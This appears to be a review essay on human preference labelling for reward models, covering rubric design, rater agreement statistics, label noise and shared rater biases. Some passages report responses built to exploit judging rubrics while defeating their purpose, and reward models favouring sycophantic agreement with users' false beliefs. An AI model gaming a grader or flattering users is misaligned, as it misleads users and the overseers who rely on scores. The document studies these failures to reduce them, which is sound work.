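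Rewriting a rubric seems to work better when the editor has human judgements to go by. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a model rate each item several times, reasoning before each rating, and kept only the reasoning that led to the rating a person had given. Another model condensed this reasoning into step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each score. AI raters using the new guidelines agreed more with one another and with people.

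Han and Kim similarly recommend using disagreement to find the unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what they should mean. A human panel has an advantage over their editor because its members can say what they want from a response and ask the developer what a clause was for. But the members have no more information than the editor about how people outside the panel would judge responses, unless they collect some. Han and Kim allowed only one round of editing, so their experiment can't show whether more rounds would help.

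### Rubrics that raters agree on but models can exploit

A clear rubric may also be easy to satisfy with a bad response. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer asking about a shop's returns policy. A judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day limit when the policy allows 30. Several judges could agree perfectly and all make this mistake, which matters most when the scores are used in training.

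The Amazon researchers tested how easily a response could exploit each criterion in a rubric. An attacking model wrote responses meant to score well on the criterion while violating its purpose, and a judge model scored them from 0 to 10. A third model, which didn't see the scores, decided whether the high-scoring responses were exploits. The fool rate is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and were classified as exploits by the third model. Human annotators confirmed 72.7 percent of the third model's exploit verdicts, so the rates are more useful for comparing rubrics than as exact measures.

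Agreement among judges was a poor guide to the fool rate. On Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses, a rubric that one automatic method extracted from people's preferences had an alpha of 0.805 and a fool rate of 68.7 percent. A rubric that another automatic method wrote from a description of the task had almost the same alpha, 0.811, but a fool rate of 29.5 percent.

Roy and colleagues then repaired a rubric of their own in two ways. First, they kept only the criteria on which the response people preferred usually scored higher. A criterion about length, for instance, may clearly separate two responses, but it doesn't help predict which one people will choose if they prefer the longer one only half the time.

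The second repair rewrote criteria after examining the responses that had fooled the judge. The new wording might name something that earns no credit, or cap the score of a response that lacks an essential quality. The researchers accepted an edit if it lowered the fool rate without reducing agreement on a development set. They also tried a version without this condition. The table gives averages over four preference datasets. Accuracy is how often AI judges using the rubric picked the response that people had preferred.

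| Rubric | Alpha | Fool rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Criteria selected by human preferences | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| Criteria rewritten, with agreement protected | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| Criteria rewritten, without that condition | 0.488 | 29.9% | 64.8% |

Selecting criteria by human preferences improved accuracy by 3.6 percentage points but lowered agreement, measured by alpha. Rewriting cut the fool rate by 10.4 points and lowered agreement slightly, but did not improve accuracy. These results are for AI judges, and a human panel might notice an invented returns policy that a model misses. Still, a panel that accepted new wording only when its agreement rose would have rejected these changes. A panel could run a similar test by asking an outsider to write a bad response that the draft rubric would favour.

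## What more consistent labels do for a reward model

Developers want raters to agree because they expect consistent labels to produce a better reward model. The size of the improvement depends on the kind of errors in the labels. If raters make random mistakes, more consistent labels help in much the same way as buying more labels. Consistency doesn't help with a mistake that every rater makes, such as always choosing the more fluent answer.

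### Random error

Suppose that a share p of careful raters prefer response A to response B, and that a lapse of attention reverses each label with probability e. The share of labels favouring A is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the share of labels that favor A is 0.68. The fitted Bradley-Terry score gap shrinks by nearly half, from 1.39 at a preference rate of 0.8 to 0.75 at 0.68, but A keeps the higher score. Random error multiplies the distance between the preference rate and 0.5 by 1 − 2e, so it can't reverse the order of two responses unless it flips more than half the labels.

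Most pairs appear only once in a reward model's training data, so the model has to learn from patterns across many pairs, such as a tendency to prefer accurate answers. If random error flips a fraction e of the labels, it multiplies the strength of every pattern by 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect a faint pattern is inversely proportional to the square of its strength, so random error multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2e)².

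We can estimate e from how often raters agree. If each pair has one right answer and raters err independently, two raters agree at a rate of (1 − e)² + e². OpenAI's 73 percent agreement on summaries in 2020 implies an error rate of about 16 percent. When each response wins half the time, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to kappa.

| Agreement between two raters | Implied error rate | Kappa | Labels needed, compared with error-free labels |
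|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 24.5% | 0.26 | 3.8 times as many |
| 73% | 16% | 0.46 | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.25 times |

Under these assumptions, raising agreement from 73 to 90 percent helps about as much as collecting 74 percent more labels. The table overstates the error when people reasonably want different things from a response, because some of their disagreement is then not error.

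### Experiments with added noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested these effects in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by deliberately adding errors to labels. A large reward model first labelled pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. After adding the errors, they trained a smaller language model directly on the labels with Direct Preference Optimization. They then counted how often the large reward model preferred the smaller model's responses after training to its responses before training.

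With less than 30 percent of labels wrong, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45 percent of labels wrong, but did harm at 50 percent. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: equally likely flips on every pair, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. None consistently favoured a quality such as length, so the experiment did not test the effect of a bias that labellers share.

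Random label errors show up in a reward model's scores before they show up in its accuracy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30 percent of the labels in four public datasets. The resulting reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy, but if a model's best accuracy is 70 percent, guessing would keep 71 percent of it. As the noise increased, the models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, as the formula above implies.

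Wu (2026) measured this change in the scores in *Aligning to Illusions* by training two kinds of reward model on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with up to half of the labels swapped. The average score gap halved at 16 percent swapped labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. For a pair with p = 0.8, the formula gives a halving point of 22 percent, which is between the two. Yet swapping 10 percent of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss the damage.

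Noise also made the models rely more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them swapped. In a best-of-N test, a reward model trained with half the labels swapped chose responses that the model trained on the original labels scored no higher than random ones. The scores that the model trained on swapped labels gave its own choices still rose as it had more responses to choose from.

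Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30 percent left it largely intact. This matters for a panel because the clauses it adds to a rubric mostly settle close calls. But reversing every label in a group is an extreme test, since raters who find a pair hard tend to choose almost at random.

Studies also measure noise in different ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. With a quarter of the labels random, its reward model scored 80.4 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model gives the better response a higher score. With half random, it scored 75.7 percent. A random label is correct about half the time, so the error rates were only about 12.5 and 25 percent.

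More data can make up for such noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that a trend seen with clean labels persisted when noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. The paper's theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to emerge when labels are noisy.

### Mistakes that raters share

Agreement rates don't reveal mistakes that all raters share. If every rater wrongly chooses the longer response in the same 20 percent of pairs and judges the rest correctly, they still agree on every pair. If they made errors independently at the same rate, two raters would agree on only 68 percent of pairs. Shared errors also don't average out as the developer adds labels.

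Removing random error can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose 70 percent of careful raters prefer the longer of two equally good responses. If 20 percent of labels are then flipped at random, 62 percent of labels favour the longer response, and the fitted score gap between the longer and shorter responses is 0.49. A new rubric that removes all the random error but doesn't mention length would raise the gap to 0.85.

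Training methods that correct for random noise may not correct for this kind of error. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that depended on response length. When length-dependent flips affected at least 20 percent of labels, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how a reward model trained on unlimited data behaves when raters favour responses that agree with a user's false belief. For pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, they took the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. The log-odds are positive if most raters prefer agreement and negative if most prefer the correction. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the average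 of these log-odds across pairs is positive.

A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones. If agreeing responses win 60 percent of the time on nine pairs and 1 percent on a tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09. The reward model would score correction higher, even though most raters preferred agreement on nine of the ten pairs.

The researchers also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the responses that endorsed the error scored higher on average. When the reward models were used to pick the best response from a larger set, the chosen response endorsed the error more often on these prompts and less often on the others. The researchers did not trace the scores back to particular labels, so it's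 unclear how much of the problem came from raters.

Reward models can also rely on a feature more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one response used a list, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. They then rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, though the correlations varied by feature and people did tend to like lists. A panel that checks only its own choices could therefore miss a preference that training has magnified.

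Scoring responses directly against written criteria can block some shared biases. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had AI models recommend jobs, then reversed a growing share of the preference labels that went against gender stereotypes. Language models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, and their film recommendations were also more stereotyped. Models trained with a weighted sum of scores on written criteria picked up very little of the bias.

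The criteria gave this protection because they could be used to penalise unequal treatment but not to favour either gender. A bias can still get in through criteria that happen to correlate with it. In another experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, the weights fitted to one AI model's preferences rewarded flattery, but the researchers could see this and correct it. A Delphi rubric used only to instruct raters wouldn't offer these protections, because the reward model would learn from the labels without access to the criteria.

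### HelpSteer2-Preference

NVIDIA made the labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) more consistent by filtering them. Three to five people compared each pair of responses and said how much better one was. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489 for the raw labels and rose to 0.843 after the team applied the same kind of filter as in HelpSteer3. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

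The best reward model trained on these labels scored 94.1 on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others in October 2024, so a few thousand filtered pairs can be enough to fine-tune a strong model, in this case one with 70 billion parameters. But the experiments compared training methods, not levels of consistency. The Bradley-Terry versions scored between 91.5 and 94.1 on the same filtered data, and the team reports no model trained on the raw labels.

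Wang and colleagues cite a large gap in scores between datasets. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60 percent after training on HH-RLHF or either of two other older datasets, and above 80 percent after training on HelpSteer2. These datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so label quality can't explain the whole gap.

Filtering by agreement would not remove a bias that raters share. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. The team suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured what they had read last. If different raters saw the responses in different orders, a preference for the one read last would appear as disagreement.

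The annotators also explained their choices, but a model trained to write explanations before its verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained to give only the verdict. People's explanations are not always a reliable record of why they chose. Wu asked 50 people to justify their choices and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. They failed to object to 91 percent of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. A Delphi organiser who collects reasons should therefore keep both responses and the recorded choice visible.

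### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined strict human checking with AI labelling on a much larger scale. The Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million. People verified a small set of labels, and AI models used similar human-verified examples to label more pairs. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on the results, looked for pairs it got wrong, and selected similar ones for the next round. In a second stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

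One experiment comes close to testing what a rubric adds. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, with a different amount of help for each. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores over several tests.

| Help given to annotators | Reward model's score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
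| Also notes on the task and guidelines written for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point advantage from the notes and guidelines could be mostly a difference between the sets. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are much better evidence of an effect. That protocol required annotators to look up facts and to have an AI model run code, so it probably made the labels more accurate as well as more consistent. The team did not report agreement in the three conditions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of consistency.

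In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model. AI filtering without human examples added only 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on some discarded pairs and added those pairs to the 26 million. The average score of their best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would not have helped, so many of the original labels on those pairs must have been consistently wrong.

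### Changing only the labels

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which keeps the same pairs and changes only their labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in OpenAI's summary data. Language models trained on the new labels did better overall than those trained on the old ones.

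The new labels were more consistent because they all followed one model's scores. But that model had learned from the original raters and would have picked up their shared habits. If the raters favoured long responses, the model would have reversed some labels that correctly favoured short ones. The gain suggests that removing inconsistency can help, but the relabelling may also have strengthened a bias.

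More accurate reward models seem to produce better language models. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) cleaned HH-RLHF with repeated judgements from GPT-4, then used the cleaned data to test four reward models of about the same size. The reward models' accuracy on mixed questions was 46.3, 70.2, 72.0 and 78.2 percent. The language models trained with them scored −8.5, −8.2, −7.7 and −7.5, in the same order, where higher is better. The reward models had different developers and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that cleaner labels caused the improvement.

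### Rubrics drawn from 70 pairs

A small set of labels can also help an AI judge without the need to train a new reward model. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs to find criteria for such a judge. For each pair, a language model proposed criteria that would explain the recorded preference. If a judge using the criteria picked the wrong response, the model revised them, up to ten times. The system then selected criteria that overlapped as little as possible and grouped them under five headings. After 70 pairs, the system had about 60 criteria, and new pairs stopped adding useful ones.

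The table gives accuracy on RewardBench2, a harder version of RewardBench. All but the last row use the language model Qwen3-8B or a reward model built on it.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with no rubric | 74.37% |
| Qwen3-8B with a general judging prompt written by people | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-8B with criteria from 70 human-labelled pairs | 80.91% |
| Qwen3-8B with criteria drawn from AI-labelled pairs | 80.54% |
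| Skywork-Reward-V2, trained from Qwen3-8B on 26 million pairs | 78.20% |
| Best trained reward model in the comparison | 86.50% |

The rubric raised accuracy by 6.5 points over no rubric, but the 70 pairs account for only about the last two points, since a general prompt written by people already did better than the matching Skywork model. The judge could already read and reason about responses, and the pairs helped identify which criteria to apply. For a stronger judge, Claude-4-Sonnet, the human-labelled pairs raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

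Xie and colleagues did not compare consistent with inconsistent human labels, or a panel's labels with a crowd's. The 70 human-labelled pairs came from HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA had already filtered for agreement. The results suggest that a few pairs can be enough to write a useful rubric, but not that a Delphi panel has to label them. The method also depends on the criteria matching what people want. Roy and colleagues found that judges can agree on a rubric on which bad responses can easily score well.

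### What a panel can afford to label

A panel's time limits how many labels it can produce. If five panellists each judge 30 pairs an hour, four rounds of 100 pairs would take about 67 hours of paid work in total and yield 400 labelled pairs. At that rate, it would take nearly 1,200 hours in total for all five to label every pair in even a small dataset like HelpSteer2-Preference.

If random error is the only problem, a developer can choose between groups of labelers by comparing prices. A label from a group with 90 percent agreement is worth about 1.7 labels from a crowd with 73 percent agreement, so the crowd is the better buy if the other group's labels cost more than 1.7 times as much. Paying three crowd workers to judge the same pair is also poor value for training if new pairs are cheap. If each worker is wrong 16 percent of the time, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time,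 which makes the majority label worth 1.6 single labels for three times the price.

Cheap labels don't make up for a mistake that labelers share. A panel is worth more if it notices that crowd workers prefer long answers and adds a rubric clause against favoring length. It is unlikely to do so if its own members share the preference.

Choosing pairs that suit the task can also matter more than having a larger number of them. Shen and colleagues concluded this after finding that 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset produced a better reward model than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

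To get enough labels for training, the developer must pass the panel's rubric to other people or to AI judges. AI judges can label far more pairs, but Xie and colleagues got their best results by having theirs vote five times on each comparison, which takes more computation than a single score from a reward model. They also used their judge to label pairs for training another language model. With a correction for style, that model won 57.0 percent of comparisons, against 50.3 percent for one trained with Skywork's reward model. Without the correction, it won 54.2 percent and the Skywork-trained model won 55.1 percent, so its advantage came from relying less on style.

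The panel can pass on its labelled pairs along with the rubric. In the Skywork project, showing AI models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points compared with AI filtering without those examples. A few hundred pairs from a panel would be too few for most reward models to learn from, but they could serve as examples for the judges that label the rest.

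## What a small panel's agreement says about other raters

A panel's agreement score measures how closely its own members agree. A developer who gives the panel's rubric to hundreds of crowd workers needs to know how people outside the panel would judge the same responses. The developer can infer this from the score only if the panellists resemble a random sample of the people who might have served in their place, and small panels rarely do.

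### Raters as a sample or as the whole group

Two versions of the intraclass correlation differ on this point:

ICC(2,1) = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

ICC(3,1) = V_items / (V_items + V_error)

- V_items is the variance that comes from real differences between the responses.
- V_raters is the variance that arises because some raters give higher scores than others across the board.
- V_error is the remaining variance.

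ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a random sample and estimates how closely two people from the same population would match. ICC(3,1) treats them as the only raters of interest. An organiser who will always use the same three people can learn how strict each one is and adjust for it, so ICC(3,1) leaves out differences in strictness. ICC(2,1) includes them because the organiser can't adjust for raters who haven't been hired yet. If the variance is 1.0 between items, 0.5 between raters and 0.5 residual, the same scores give an ICC(2,1) of 0.50 and an ICC(3,1) of 0.67.

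The two figures are closer for preference labels, where strictness matters little and V_raters is near zero. ICC(2,1) also assumes that the raters were drawn at random from the population of interest, which the calculation can't check. Five colleagues from one office will produce an ICC(2,1), but it is not an estimate for the public.

### Error bars that leave out the choice of raters

Researchers often put a confidence interval around an agreement score by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the data, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how much the score might change with different items, but not with different raters, because the raters stay the same throughout.

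In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five observers judged how strong a political challenger looked in 40 newspaper articles. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff calculated about a 1 percent chance that the true alpha was below 0.70.

According to the same article, observers should be "common enough to be found elsewhere", because the point of measuring reliability is to learn whether other people would produce the same data. But the interval comes from resampling pairs of judgements by these five observers, so it can't show what alpha another five would reach. It is probably too narrow even for the original five, because the resampling treats the 239 pairs as independent although they come from only 159 judgements.

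An invented case gives an idea of the missing uncertainty. Suppose that some raters fit in better than others, so that each one typically raises or lowers the kappa of any pair they belong to by 0.1. The choice of raters alone then gives the average kappa of k raters a standard error of

2 × 0.1 / √k

The standard error is 0.12 with three raters, 0.09 with five, and 0.08 with six. With five raters, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.18 on either side of the estimate. Labelling thousands more items would not reduce the standard error.

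Resampling the raters as well as the texts works if there are many raters. With only three, seven in nine resamples include the same person more than once, which inflates agreement because a person always agrees with a copy of themselves. It is better for a small panel to report the agreement between each pair of members, so that readers can see whether the average depends on one person. When a newcomer replaced one of the three annotators in the stigma study, agreement fell much more than it normally would with a new sample of texts.

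### An example with shared views

Panellists can also agree because they have the same opinions about particular responses. A common employer, like that of the six Spring Health clinicians, is one possible source of such opinions, and weeks of discussing a rubric are another. Suppose that each score is the sum of three independent parts:

score = true quality + view shared within the rater's group + individual error

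If their variances are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, the total variance is 2.0. Two members of the same panel share the first two parts, so their scores correlate at 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80. Two raters from different groups share only the quality, so their scores correlate at 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50.

Averaging five panellists' scores divides the variance from individual error by five but does not reduce the variance from their shared view. The variance of their average is 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 1.68, and its correlation with true quality is 1/√1.68 = 0.77. If the five raters come from five different groups, averaging also divides the variance from group views by five. The variance of the average is then 1.0 + (0.6 + 0.4)/5 = 1.20, and the correlation is 1/√1.20 = 0.91.

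| | Five members of one panel | Five raters from five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of the five-person average | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of the average with true quality | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The panel looks better on both measures of reliability but is worse at judging quality. Enlarging it would hardly help, because even a panel of thousands would reach only 0.79, while two raters from different groups already reach 0.82.

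These numbers are invented, and other numbers could reverse the result. If work on the rubric cut both the panel's shared view and its individual error to 0.1, the panel's average rating would correlate with quality at 0.94, higher than the five outsiders' average. The original panel would also do better than the outsiders if they were careless enough to raise the sum of their group views and errors from 1.0 to more than 3.4. If all five groups had the same bias, such as a liking for long answers, drawing raters from different groups would not remove it.

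The comparison also depends on what the labels are for. If the developer wants the panel's own standard, including the view its members share, the panel's average correlates with that target at 0.98 and the outsiders' average at 0.72.

### Comparing separate groups of raters

A panel can't work out from its own scores which case it is in, because quality and a shared view both lead its members to score a response alike. It takes a second group to tell them apart. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose a measure for this purpose, which they call cross-kappa:

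κ_x = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item, one from each group. D_e is the same average when the two labels can come from any items. A cross-kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between the groups, and 0 means agreement at chance level. If each group has one rater who sorts items into categories, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

Two groups whose members disagree among themselves will also disagree with each other, so Wong and colleagues divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal kappas. The result approximates the correlation between the groups' average scores after removing individual error. For two panels like the one in the invented example, this value would be 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63.

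The Google researchers tested the measure on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos on the same platform with the same form.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa in the first city | Kappa in the second city | Cross-kappa | Adjusted cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
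| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For sadness, raters agreed with people in another city almost as well as with people in their own. For awe, agreement between cities (cross-kappa) was low mostly because raters within each city also disagreed with one another. The contentment ratings show why a panel's internal agreement may not extend to other raters. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another more than raters in either of the other cities did, but their agreement with raters in those cities was at chance level.

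Contemplation follows a similar pattern. Kappa was 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.05 in Mexico City, while cross-kappa between Kuala Lumpur and each of the others was 0.04. An organiser who picked the most consistent group for either emotion would have chosen the one whose labels agreed least with those from the other cities. The data can't show which city read the faces correctly, so this doesn't mean that group was wrong. Wong and colleagues point out that a bootstrap interval would miss such differences because it assumes a fixed population of raters.

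Cross-kappa inherits a weakness from Cohen's kappa, which Hayes and Krippendorff reject for reliability studies because systematic differences between observers can inflate it. Wong and colleagues build on kappa because two separate groups may well use a label at different rates, and they don't want to treat the groups as interchangeable. A developer who uses cross-kappa should therefore report how often each group chose each label. The weakness matters less when raters choose between two responses in random order.

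Wong and colleagues suggest checking a crowdsourced dataset by having a trusted group relabel a random part of it, with at least two labels per item from each group. Two Delphi panels that never see each other's feedback could be compared in the same way, and splitting one panel in two takes no extra labelling time. With the invented variances, the average of two separate panels of three correlates with quality at 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a single panel of six. A single pair of panels would still give only a rough idea of how much panels differ, and Wong and colleagues had not yet worked out confidence intervals for their measure.

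### Testing a coding scheme on its authors

A fair test of a coding scheme is stricter than the one a panel usually runs on itself. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a user guide for a text-analysis program, Krippendorff says that coders must work independently, not discuss the task with one another, and know only the written instructions. Other people with common qualifications must be able to replace them.

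Krippendorff also lists departures from these conditions that make agreement "deceptively higher". Researchers may choose close acquaintances or people with a stake in the outcome as raters, train them thoroughly without recording how, let them discuss how to interpret the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus. A panel that tests its own rubric departs in most of these ways. Its members already know what they meant by each clause, so their agreement can't show whether the wording conveys that meaning to other raters.

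The panel's own agreement score is still useful despite this objection. If even the people who wrote a clause apply it differently, the clause needs more work, and the panel can find that out in an afternoon. Krippendorff also accepts training and shared understanding as long as researchers can pass them on to coders elsewhere. A panel could try to do this by recording each disputed pair with the reasons for its decision and giving new raters this record along with the rubric. Agreement among the new raters would then test the rubric and the record together.

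*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) shows how agreement among the people who wrote a coding scheme can look like a more general result. The five researchers, all at one American university, wanted to know which human values appear in preference data. They drew up a codebook of seven categories from 120 articles, then held several rounds of discussion and practice coding. Each then independently labelled which value was expressed in the same 200 conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, and their alpha was 0.85. They did not label which response was better.

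Obi and colleagues concluded that multiple coders can apply the categories consistently once they understand them. The score supports this for five people who built the codebook and practised together, but the paper reports no test with outside coders. The team included people from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, so a common nationality doesn't explain the agreement. But they did share a workplace, the practice sessions and categories they describe as mainly Western.

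Outsiders might struggle with one boundary in the codebook. A user who asks where to get a flu vaccination is seeking information, while one who asks which branch of the military has the most personnel is pursuing "wisdom/knowledge", because they have no immediate use for the answer. Someone who had read only the definitions could easily put the military question in the first category. These two categories account for 68 percent of the 6,501 preferences the team went on to label.

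The team then trained a small language model on four-fifths of its labels, and the model predicted the rest with about 80 percent accuracy. The labels therefore follow learnable patterns, but the model had about 5,200 labeled examples to learn from, whereas a crowd worker would rely mostly on the document.

### Whom the labels should speak for

A panel's shared view is an error only if the developer wanted something else. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. A small panel suits some of these roles better than others.

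Raters who act as an extension of the designers apply the designers' beliefs and preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. A designer who thinks a label is wrong has no reason to keep it. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A small panel fits this role well if its members are the designers or people who know their thinking. Discussion that brings the members closer to the designers' view then improves the panel's labels, and the right check is to compare those labels with the designers' own.

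Raters who provide evidence tell the designers something the designers don't already know, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. A few specialists may be enough to establish a fact, but they have to judge independently. If five pharmacists separately reject the same dose, the dose is probably wrong. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they first saw that most of the group had rejected it, because some may have been influenced by the majority.

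Coyne finds a conflict of this kind in Anthropic's 2022 project. The company let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which is appropriate if the labels are meant as evidence of the workers' own views. But its researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' judgements with the workers'. Coyne accepts that this may have been necessary in practice.

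A panel of five is poor evidence of a community's opinion, even if the developer picks its members at random. If 30 percent of the community holds a view, there is a 17 percent chance that nobody on the panel holds it and a 16 percent chance that most of the panel does. Pressing the members to agree then removes what little information the panel gave about how opinion is divided.

Raters with authority have some right to decide the matter because of who they are, not what they know. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He thinks they need a mandate, which requires selecting them randomly or representatively from the population and getting the designers' consent to let them decide. Five clinicians whom a company has chosen for their expertise have no such mandate. Coyne also argues that authority can't be combined with extension, because choosing raters who agree with the designers,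 calibrating them with worked examples and overruling them when they deviate all suppress the independence that gives their decisions weight.

Those are ordinary steps in getting people to apply a rubric consistently. A developer can take them and say openly that the labels express its own standard. It becomes a problem if the developer presents the labels as the verdict of independent experts or the public, because the raters then appear responsible for the model's behaviour while the developer keeps control. Coyne calls this mismatch between apparent responsibility and actual control misattribution.

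Coyne thinks agreement scores suit extension and evidence about facts, but not authority or evidence about public opinion. He also suspects that unclear roles cause some of the low agreement in existing projects. A rater told only to check that a response is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. A panel could remove this ambiguity with one sentence at the top of its rubric saying which to apply.

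Coyne recommends having different groups decide on different qualities of a model's responses. Designers could mostly settle the tone, knowledgeable raters could judge accuracy, and a representative group could decide whether the model should take sides in political controversies. For a rubric, this would mean each group writes the clauses on its own quality. Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each quality counts. That problem is hard to avoid with preference labels, because the rater has to combine all the qualities in one choice.

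### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Two of these roles, authority and evidence about public opinion, need raters who have views of their own. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters don't, especially on questions of value. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seem to have had no opinion and answered anyway. Experiments have also found that people form preferences on the spot. For example, they choose differently when a 90 percent survival rate is described as a 10 percent mortality rate.

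Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds. A rater may have no view, may construct one during the task from whatever stands out, may answer a different question from the one the developer meant, or may hold a genuine, lasting preference. The researchers want developers to find out which kind of labels they have before deciding how to combine them. Otherwise, a method for representing diverse preferences may preserve differences that are only noise.

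The best reply is that an unstable choice can still be informative, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. A rater who picks response A 75 percent of the time has a weak but measurable preference, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a score gap of 1.1. They also concede that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that many raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

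A rater with no preference does limited harm if the responses are shown in random order. That rater will pick each response about half the time, which weakens the signal from the other labels but doesn't favour either response.

The reply works less well when raters choose based on something irrelevant. A rater who has no opinion about the content but always picks the more confidently worded response will appear in the data to have a firm preference. Repeating the same pair won't reveal this problem, but rewording the responses while keeping their content the same might, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks of this sort.

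A Delphi panel could make such labels harder to detect. Members with no settled view of a pair have little reason to resist the majority, so they may move towards it and help write a rubric clause that supports it. Fresh raters can then apply the clause consistently, and the reward model learns a firm preference that nobody held before the panel met. To catch this early, the organiser could offer a "no preference" option and repeat some pairs in different words before anyone sees feedback. Survey answers change a lot when people are allowed to say "I don't know", and panellists' choices might too.

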